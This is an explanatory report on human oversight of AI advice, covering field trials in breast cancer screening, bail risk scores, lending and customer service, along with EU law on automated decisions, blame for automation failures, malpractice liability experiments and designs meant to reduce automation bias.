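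In a study of 40 rare-disease cases, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians did better with AI advice than without it, but slightly worse than the AI alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 36 cases correctly. In 23 cases, most of the physicians were right without its help, and this rose to 33 cases with its help. The majority then got one case right that the AI got wrong, and missed four that it got right.

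## What has happened in hospitals, courts and banks?

AI advice has had mixed results in hospitals, courts and banks. Breast cancer screening in Sweden improved when radiologists had AI support, and a lender in China had fewer defaults with AI advice, but a risk score did not make a Wisconsin court's bail decisions measurably more accurate. Most field trials compare staff who have an AI with staff who don't, so they measure the value of the AI, not of giving staff the final say.

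### Breast cancer screening

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this with AI-supported screening by randomly assigning 105,934 women, about half to each arrangement. The AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers. At least one radiologist still read and judged every scan.

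| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The women screened with AI had 12 per cent fewer cancers between screenings, but chance could easily explain this (p = 0.41). The true difference could be anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. Gommers and colleagues had planned to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase, which they narrowly did.

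The rise in detection is better established (p = 0.031), but it doesn't mean that radiologists with AI missed far fewer fast-growing cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without, which implies about 82 and 93 cancers, respectively, between screenings. The detection rates in the table imply that radiologists found roughly 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without, which matches the 29 per cent increase in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

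Radiologists with AI found nearly 80 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared among their patients before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been discovered in that time. Finding them early may save lives, though some may have been growing too slowly to do any harm.

The AI also determined how many radiologists read each scan, which is closer to delegation than to advice, so the improvement cannot be attributed to its advice alone. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. If that means 44 per cent fewer readings, about 88 per cent of scans went to one radiologist instead of two.

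Sorting could have raised or lowered detection. Using one reader instead of two removes a chance to notice a cancer, but a radiologist who knows that the AI sent a scan for double reading may search it more carefully. To isolate the effect of the advice, the trial would have needed a third group in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help.

The results describe the whole screening process, so they don't show how often radiologists agreed with the AI. False alarms did not become more common, which is encouraging because wrong suggestions often misled the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues tested. The comparison also doesn't show how well radiologists would read images without AI after getting used to it, which was the concern in the Polish colonoscopy study.

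### A risk score for judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the person until the case is resolved, and on what terms. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges choose mainly between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail (money the person must deposit before release). To help with this decision, dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system that uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation.

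Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe is the first real-world randomised trial of such a score. Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details such as the person's job and family ties.

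The first analysis covered 1,891 people. Judges gave signature bonds in 74.8 per cent of cases when they did not see the score and 74.4 per cent when they did. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared each decision with the recommendation. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when they had not seen it and 24.5 per cent when they had. The score evidently affected which people had to pay bail, even though the overall proportion barely changed.

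It is harder to tell whether those changes improved decisions. A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by imposing bail on someone who would have behaved well without it. Researchers can count the first kind of error but not the second, because nobody knows what a person on bail would have done under a signature bond.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Let *g* be the share of all arrested people who would behave well on a signature bond, and *r* the share who receive one and do behave well. The share who face unnecessary bail is then *g* − *r*. Nobody knows *g*, but it should be the same with and without the score, so it cancels out when researchers compare the two groups:

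change in error rate = change in share released who offend − change in share released who behave well

"Released" here means given a signature bond. Without the score, 22.4 per cent of people received a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 52.4 per cent received one and committed no new crime. With the score, the shares were 21.3 and 53.1 per cent. The error rate therefore fell by slightly less than 2 percentage points. By the same calculation, the error rate rose by about 1 point for missed court dates and 2 points for violent crimes.

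All three changes could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the score did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. But by a rough calculation, the margins of error are between 5 and 7 points, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The court also handled cases both with and without the score, and judges who had seen many scores may have started to apply similar reasoning to cases without one. That would make the score's effect look smaller than it was.

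No one in the trial had bail set by the score alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate limits on how well it would have done. For missed court dates and violent crimes, following every recommendation would have produced significantly more errors than the judges made, whether or not they saw the score. The score too often recommended bail for people who would have behaved well without it. Replacing judges with a large language model also gave worse results.

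Letting judges overrule the score therefore protected many people from unnecessary bail. This conclusion assumes that an unnecessary bail order is as bad as a missed court date or a violent crime, and a county might not agree. Imai and colleagues calculate that the score's recommendations are probably too severe unless a county considers new crimes and missed court dates very serious.

They also found tentative signs that the score affected men and women differently. Among women, 79 per cent received signature bonds without the score and 84 per cent with it. Among men, 74 per cent received them without the score and 72 per cent with it. The score uses neither sex nor race, so any widening of the gap came from how judges responded to it or from differences in criminal history. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

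### When judges are harsher than the score

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges there departed from the same score mostly by being harsher. They made this first decision from files, without a hearing at which the lawyers or the person arrested could speak.

| Share of all cases | Dane County, score not shown | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score not shown | Utah, score shown |
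|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge imposed bail against the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge released the person without bail against the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All departures from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

In both places, showing judges the recommendation made them about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Utah judges still departed from it in more than half of all cases, so official advice can have little influence even when it is given on thousands of decisions.

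The Utah judges may have been harsh in some cases because they recognised risks that the score did not reflect. Among people for whom the score recommended release, and whose judge had not seen it, 9.8 per cent of those released without bail had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.0 per cent of those on whom the judge imposed bail. But this comparison can't show whether the judges were right, because bail can itself affect what people do afterwards, and people in jail have fewer chances to offend.

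Observational research is less favourable to judges. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2018 study that compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions and found that stricter judges did not concentrate their strictness on the riskiest defendants. A model trained to imitate the judges reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their usual reasoning more consistently. In later work that the review covers, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and that a statistical model would do better in those cases.

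These studies had to estimate what would have happened under a model's decisions, whereas the Dane County trial could rely on random assignment. However, their models were more sophisticated than the Dane County score, a points system with nine inputs. The judges in Dane County may have outperformed the score partly because it was crude. A better score might have outperformed the judges, though they would not necessarily have followed it.

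### Loan officers who improved on the algorithm

Lending provides the best field evidence that people with the final say can improve on accurate software. Yang and colleagues studied customers of the German savings bank, who decided whether to follow advice, but in other experiments the lender's staff decided.

In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), loan evaluators worked with an algorithm on real applications. The researchers varied how much information was available about each applicant and whether evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone, though the size of the gain depended on the conditions.

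The evaluators usually did best to follow the algorithm. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the gains came from a small number of overrides, and that evaluators who disagreed too much made decisions worse. Overrides were most useful when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. Seeing the reasons helped evaluators disagree in the right cases, without making them disagree much more often. The main benefit was that they wrongly refused fewer applicants, without approving significantly more people who later defaulted.

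A closely related experiment gives an idea of how large the gain can be. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang worked with a large Asian microloan company. Some evaluators saw 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and past repayments. Others saw about 60 more, including online purchases, phone use and visits to places such as cinemas and hospitals. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports the results:

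| Who decided | Share of loans that defaulted |
|---|---|
| The company's staff before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People with the larger set of facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the larger set of facts | 5.2% |
| People with the larger set of facts, the AI and its reasons | 3.1% |

Loans approved by people alone defaulted at twice the rate of those approved by the AI alone, but when people worked with the AI, the default rate was 40 per cent lower than the AI's. This is an exception to the 2024 meta-analysis, which found that when the AI was better than people, their involvement usually made its decisions worse. Lu and Zhang found that evaluators improved on the AI only when they had both the additional facts and the AI's reasons. They believe that this combination prompted evaluators to think again and to connect facts that the AI had overlooked. For example, the AI relied heavily on online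 gaming, which is more common among men, and the evaluators reduced the resulting gender bias.

However, a default rate covers only the loans a company makes. A lender can lower it by refusing more people, including some who would have repaid, so a fall to 3.1 per cent does not by itself prove that the decisions were better. Lu describes a drop in wrongful refusals in the other experiment, which makes it less likely that more refusals explain the fall, but the two experiments may not be directly comparable.

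### A lender that went back to human decisions

At one small-business lender in China, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made recommendations and officers have had the final say. The company brought people back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, which limited how much it could charge risky borrowers. It also wanted to reach more small businesses that are hard to judge from data alone.

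The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation but must record the reasons.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what they would have earned on the AI's terms. On average, loan officers increased profit, mainly by changing the loan amount. But their effect on profit varied widely from loan to loan, with a standard deviation of about 6 per cent of the amount lent.

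Loan officers contributed more when their notes included information that was hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why the borrower faced a lawsuit. They contributed less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours. Personal ties, pressure to approve loans and tiredness are plausible explanations.

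In July 2024, the company began to take defaults explicitly into account when evaluating officers. After that, officers' local knowledge was more valuable, and personal ties and pressure to approve loans did less harm. But tiredness and reluctance to trust the AI did more harm.

The study can't measure the full value of the officers' final say, because it covers only approved loans. It leaves out the money officers saved by refusing bad borrowers and the profit they lost by refusing good ones. The AI's profits are also estimates, although Chen and colleagues got similar results when they calculated them in other ways.

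An earlier experiment shows why a lender might prefer to delegate decisions to a machine. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams examined 140,000 car-loan applications randomly assigned to human or machine underwriting. The machine's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and defaulted 6.8 per cent less often. The gap came mainly from complex loans and those where underwriters' own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. The experiment compared people with machines, so it doesn't show whether people advised by the machine would have done better than either alone.

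### Customer-service staff who can edit or ignore suggestions

Advice can also harm the people who need it least. On Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, customer-service agents handle refunds, exchanges and other problems by text chat. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied a four-week trial in early 2024 with 5,940 first-year agents. Alibaba randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

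Agents with the assistant used its suggestions in only 21.5 per cent of chats, and usually sent them unchanged. Almost 18 per cent of these agents never used it, while 6 per cent used it in every chat. The freedom to edit or reject suggestions was not enough to persuade most agents to use them regularly, although daily use increased during the trial.

Access to the assistant reduced the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9 per cent and the length of the whole chat by 1.1 per cent. Customers' average rating rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant helped agents to communicate without giving them any new power to solve problems, since Alibaba's rules on what they could offer stayed the same.

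The effect depended heavily on how good the agents had been before. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings. It lowered ratings by 0.28 points among the fifth with the highest, and slightly more of their customers returned with the same problem.

The best agents used the assistant less than half as often as the weakest, so heavier reliance does not explain why they did worse. Ni and colleagues found that using the assistant led the best agents to spend more time on other customers' chats, which left the first customer waiting. A test of accuracy alone would not show this drawback of AI advice.

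Both the best and the weakest agents used the assistant only slightly more often when its diagnosis matched the problem they later recorded. The best agents used it in 19.7 per cent of chats with a match and 15.5 per cent of those without, while the weakest used it in 40.4 and 37.0 per cent. A mismatch does not prove that a suggestion was useless, and agents may have corrected some suggestions before sending them. Still, the small differences suggest that agents' use of suggestions depended more on habit than on whether the suggestions were right.

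### Trials that vary the final say

The Swedish, Wisconsin and Alibaba trials varied whether staff had the AI. Staff had the final say with or without it, so we can't tell from the results what would have happened if they had been unable to overrule it. To measure the effect of the final say, an organisation would have to give everyone the same AI and vary only how far staff could change its answers. Researchers may not be allowed to remove the final say where the law requires a human decision.

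In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores reviewers at a selective college saw for each applicant. The two models placed 73 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but reviewers' decisions hardly changed with the score they saw. This is evidence that they relied little on the scores. But the reviewers always had the final say, so the study doesn't test whether having it affects reliance.

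Researchers have studied overrides directly at a few companies. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) tested the effect of letting merchants at a car-parts retailer overrule an automated tool. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied managers at the online retailer Zalando who could override pricing algorithms.

The closest test in lending is *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019). The study covered 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later and used the same scoring service to decide how much credit to allow. The service's neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, the researchers randomly gave about half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower that limit. The others saw the recommendations but had no slider.

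Suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of other suppliers' customers. The reduction in credit risk came only from private firms with no public financial statements or social media accounts. For other firms, the extra discretion made no detectable difference, probably because the model already had most of the useful information.

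When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk but received more orders. They may have wanted sales as well as prompt payment, while the model was trained only to predict whether customers would pay on time. Overriding the model can therefore make sense for the business even when it raises the risk of late payment.

Even this experiment compared more discretion with less, because some suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation within their employers' rules. Suppliers with the slider also received messages encouraging them to use their private knowledge, so the messages may have helped as much as the slider. The results cover only the first three months, too short a time to show whether suppliers would keep using the slider selectively or start adjusting limits out of habit.

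## Who is responsible when a person has the final say over AI advice?

Under EU data protection law, an organisation stays accountable for decisions made with AI, even if an employee approved them. But patients can sue a doctor for following an AI's advice or for overriding it. After several well-known accidents, much of the blame fell on the people working most directly with the machine.

### When advice counts as a decision

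Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

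In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited banks' ability to avoid these duties by having someone other than the software make the formal decision. The case arose after a lender refused a woman a loan based on negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her her score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it used or how much each counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

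The court relied on a German court's finding that banks refused loans to consumers with poor scores in almost all cases. It held that calculating the score was already an automated decision because the score played a "determining role". If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the court reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

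Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that banks hardly ever lent to people with poor scores, although they could have. The legal status of advice can therefore depend on how far people rely on it, as well as on who has the formal authority to decide.

Judging oversight by how often people disagree with software is difficult when the software is accurate. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents, several of which warn that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. If a bank's software is right in 97 of 100 cases, a perfect loan officer would override it only three times. An officer who overrode it ten times to prove her independence would reject at least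 seven right answers.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used in credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control.

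Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty should not fall on providers alone. A provider controls the software's interface and instructions, but the organisation using the software controls the overseer's workload and working conditions, which also affect the bias. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the article should be read as including a duty to make overseers aware of the bias.

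Making people aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since flawed recommendations misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will just display a warning. They argue that because Article 14 demands effective oversight, the legal test should be whether a provider's measures make the bias less likely.

It would be hard to prove in court that an overseer deferred to the machine. A single wrong approval does not show this, and people may disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software that its provider considers fair only if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. If it selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the software fails that test. An employer might still consider the result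 fair because the difference is one person. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to need expert witnesses, who could, for example, check how quickly an overseer approved each decision.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit-scoring tools. For AI built into medical devices and other regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

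### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Accountability may be one good reason to want a loan officer's review, even if it makes decisions no more accurate. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, explain that people are usually held morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood the situation well enough. Most philosophers think software cannot be morally responsible. If software alone refuses a loan, there may be nobody who can justify the decision to the applicant.

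An applicant may also want to contest the decision. Green cites the concern that people often receive no notice of automated decisions and have no real chance to inspect or challenge them. A human decision-maker can listen to an applicant who says his file is wrong or his situation is unusual.

Another argument is about dignity. Research that Green cites found that people consider it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Many people also believe that officials should respond to each person's circumstances, which no fixed rule can fully anticipate. In Dane County, a judge could consider the risk score and also how a few weeks in jail would affect a defendant's job and children. A bail decision that takes these effects into account may be better even if it doesn't predict the defendant's behaviour any more accurately.

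These arguments don't all require a person to approve every decision. An applicant who contests a refusal needs someone to reconsider it afterwards. That person would see fewer files and might learn something new from the applicant. Respect for individual circumstances requires someone to consider each case, but an officer who clicks "confirm" after eight seconds hasn't considered it. She also can't be fully accountable for the decision if she lacked the time or information to decide differently.

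The person with the final say may still feel responsible. Faas and colleagues had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions for each emergency. Some participants could choose any of them, while for others an AI left only four, two or one available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Similarly, in the forecasting experiments, a very small amount of control increased uptake almost as much as a larger amount.

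An employer could exploit this by offering what Faas and colleagues call a "pseudo-choice", which makes someone feel and look responsible but gives them no real way to prevent harm. Participants could reject every action, for example, but rejecting them all could not save the drone, and people did it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. The experiment offers little support for keeping a person in charge of such a task. People made better decisions only when the AI left them a single option, which was also when they felt least responsible.

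### Oversight that protects the system

Green argues that people can't reliably do what human oversight rules ask of them, and that by assuming they can, the rules make it acceptable for governments to use bad algorithms. Many of the rules call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that officials must be free to override the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too heavily. But officials often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. Automation bias persists even when people are told to verify a system's output.

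*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, is one of Green's main examples. The state's supreme court worried that COMPAS, a score used to assess offenders' risk, might be biased or inaccurate, but it still allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green objects that the score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it has to be good enough to justify the change. He thinks the court should have examined the score's quality more closely instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

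In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use.

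*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named the pattern in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after operators shut off its emergency cooling pumps. News reports blamed human error, although the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank and the reading operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the local police chief soon suggested that the safety driver might face charges and that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later reported that the car's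 software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the manufacturer's automatic braking had been switched off.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes, but she objects that the blame they received did not match the control they had. A few famous accidents can't show how often operators are blamed this way, and she describes one in which they weren't. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had found the cause before the story became widely known.

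Elish writes about public blame, which can differ from legal responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers someone who reviews 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day. It argues that, under the GDPR, the organisation using the agent remains accountable even when this person approves a proposal. But it notes that no court has yet decided how to divide responsibility between such a reviewer and the organisation.

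### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green proposes that a public agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, rather than remove people and let the algorithm decide alone. The agency should rule out uses that violate basic rights, then ask how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can make it with little or no human involvement. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In intermediate cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

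Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to oversee an algorithm would have to test whether they can, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The agency would also have to publish its case and get democratic approval. The proposal follows the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

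The Dane County trial is the kind of test Green has in mind, and its results support only part of his argument. The score did not measurably improve judges' decisions, so by his standard the county had no good reason to adopt it. But in some respects the judges did better than the score would have alone. The loan officers who improved on good software are further evidence that some people can oversee an algorithm, at least when they know things it doesn't, so Green's claim about human ability is too general. His proposal still holds, because under it each agency would find out whether its own staff can oversee the algorithm.

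Laux and Ruschemeier share many of Green's doubts but would work within existing law. They want the technical standards that accompany the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and want to hold both providers and the organisations using their systems accountable. This could be quicker than holding a public vote on every algorithm, and would also cover private companies such as banks. But it addresses only the quality of oversight. Green's deeper objection is that even perfect oversight can't justify a system whose purpose is unjust, and that good oversight might make such a system harder to oppose.

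### Blame for following the AI and for overriding it

Legal scholars have warned that a doctor who follows an AI's unusual advice risks a lawsuit if the patient is harmed, because courts favour standard treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a case as potential jurors. In the case, an AI advised a doctor on the dose of a drug for ovarian cancer. The AI recommended the standard dose in some versions and five times as much in others, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

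In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, members of the German public and German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

| Treatment the doctor gave | AI's advice | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
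|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", but its other figures show that this is a misprint.)

In every group, doctors got a higher average rating for giving a treatment on the AI's advice than for giving the same treatment against it, though some of the differences could be due to chance. In 2020, the AI's support raised Americans' ratings of the doctor by 1.22 points, whichever treatment the doctor gave, while giving the standard treatment raised them by 0.68. In 2023, the AI's support raised them by 0.42 points. Changing attitudes may explain the drop, but the two experiments also recruited participants through different companies.

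Hindsight may explain part of the pattern. The patient always came to harm, so the doctor who overrode the AI seemed to have rejected good advice, which is easy to condemn afterwards. Participants also heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. They rated how reasonable a decision seemed, which does not show how often doctors would lose in court.

If real courts reacted in the same way, doctors would have a reason to defer to the AI even when their own judgement was slightly better. Suppose that 6 per cent of patients come to harm when a doctor follows the AI, and 5 per cent when she overrides it. If harmed patients win 30 per cent of cases against doctors who followed the AI and 50 per cent against those who overrode it, her risk of losing a case is 1.8 per cent if she follows it and 2.5 per cent if she doesn't, so following it is legally safer for her even though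 it harms more patients. If the AI's advice would harm 20 per cent of patients, her risk from following it would be 6 per cent, and overriding it would be legally safer. Tobia and colleagues make the same general point, that a doctor must consider how likely harm is as well as how a jury would judge it.

The incentive also depends on how much of the cost of a mistake the doctor bears. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a company whose doctors can either confirm an AI's diagnosis in five minutes or make their own in ten. Confirmed diagnoses are right 90 per cent of the time and independent ones 95 per cent. An error costs $2,000, and the doctor finds the extra effort of an independent diagnosis as unpleasant as losing $60. She will make her own diagnosis only if her share of the cost of errors is above

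extra effort / (cost of an error × gain in accuracy) = 60 / (2,000 × 0.05) = 0.60

The company, however, minimises its own costs by making doctors pay 40 per cent of the cost of mistakes. At that share, the doctors confirm the AI's answers, and the company needs five doctors instead of nine. The doctors formally have the final say, but the contract gives them an incentive not to use it. They also pay part of the cost of the mistakes this arrangement encourages.

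Xiao assumed these figures to make both outcomes possible, so they don't show what real companies do. The model also leaves out the mock jurors' leniency towards doctors who follow an AI. If confirming the AI's answer reduced what a doctor owed for an error by a fifth, the share of the cost she would have to bear before she had a reason to make her own diagnosis would rise from 60% to 100%. If the AI were more accurate than the doctor, no share would persuade her to diagnose independently, because making her pay for errors would give her another reason to confirm the AI's answer.

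### When a human check deserves trust

Organisations have a commercial reason to advertise human oversight, because it can win people over whether or not it works. It won people over at the German savings bank and in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, where participants' changes made the answers slightly worse.

A bank can therefore mislead its customers with a true statement. Suppose it says that a loan officer makes every final decision, but she has 300 files to review in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. Customers will probably assume that she would notice a serious mistake. If she usually wouldn't, the statement leads them to trust the decisions more than they should.

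A reviewer who rarely changes the software's decisions may still be useful, because good software makes few mistakes. The bank could test whether she is by planting errors and counting how many she stops, as Anthropic did with its testers. If she stopped as few as the testers did, the bank should not present her as protection against the software's mistakes. It could still honestly say that applicants can complain to her, if she has the authority to change the result and sometimes does.

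A weak check that persuades people to accept a system that is better for them can be defended when they know how weak it is. The forecasters who could change each prediction by 2 percentiles knew exactly how little control they had, and many still preferred the model on those terms. But a patient or borrower can't see how much a reviewer does. False reassurance may also remove another safeguard, since telling people that a health professional would oversee a medical AI made them less likely to want a second opinion.

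An organisation with a better system can often win people over honestly by showing them how it compares. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the machine, with no human check, once they saw that it was much more accurate than the doctor.

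## Which designs keep people willing to use AI and reduce errors?

The most promising design asks people to change an AI's answer only when they have information it lacks. Steering people towards this cut their forecasting errors by about a third in one experiment, but it is unclear whether it also makes them more willing to use the AI. Most other designs have a benefit and a drawback. Limiting how far people can adjust a forecast, for example, increases use of the AI, but the adjustments rarely improve the forecast.

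| Design | Willingness to use the AI | Accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge first, or have to stop and think | People find the system more complex | They follow fewer wrong suggestions, with no clear overall gain | Effort |
| The AI explains its advice | Little change | Better if the explanation makes the answer easy to check | Can increase reliance on wrong advice |
| The AI sometimes gives no advice | Higher among confident users, perhaps lower among others | Early signs of a gain | People decide some cases without help |
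| People adjust only for what the AI doesn't know | Unknown | Large gain in forecasting | Training |
| People decide only selected cases | Unknown | Gain in calculations | Most cases get no human decision |

### Judging first and other ways to make people think

People who see an AI's answer immediately tend to rely on their general opinion of the AI instead of checking each suggestion. A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts this habit. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pause before settling on a diagnosis. For example, a bank could require a loan officer to write down her own estimate before she sees the software's score.

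Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions with 199 people in the United States. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

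| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

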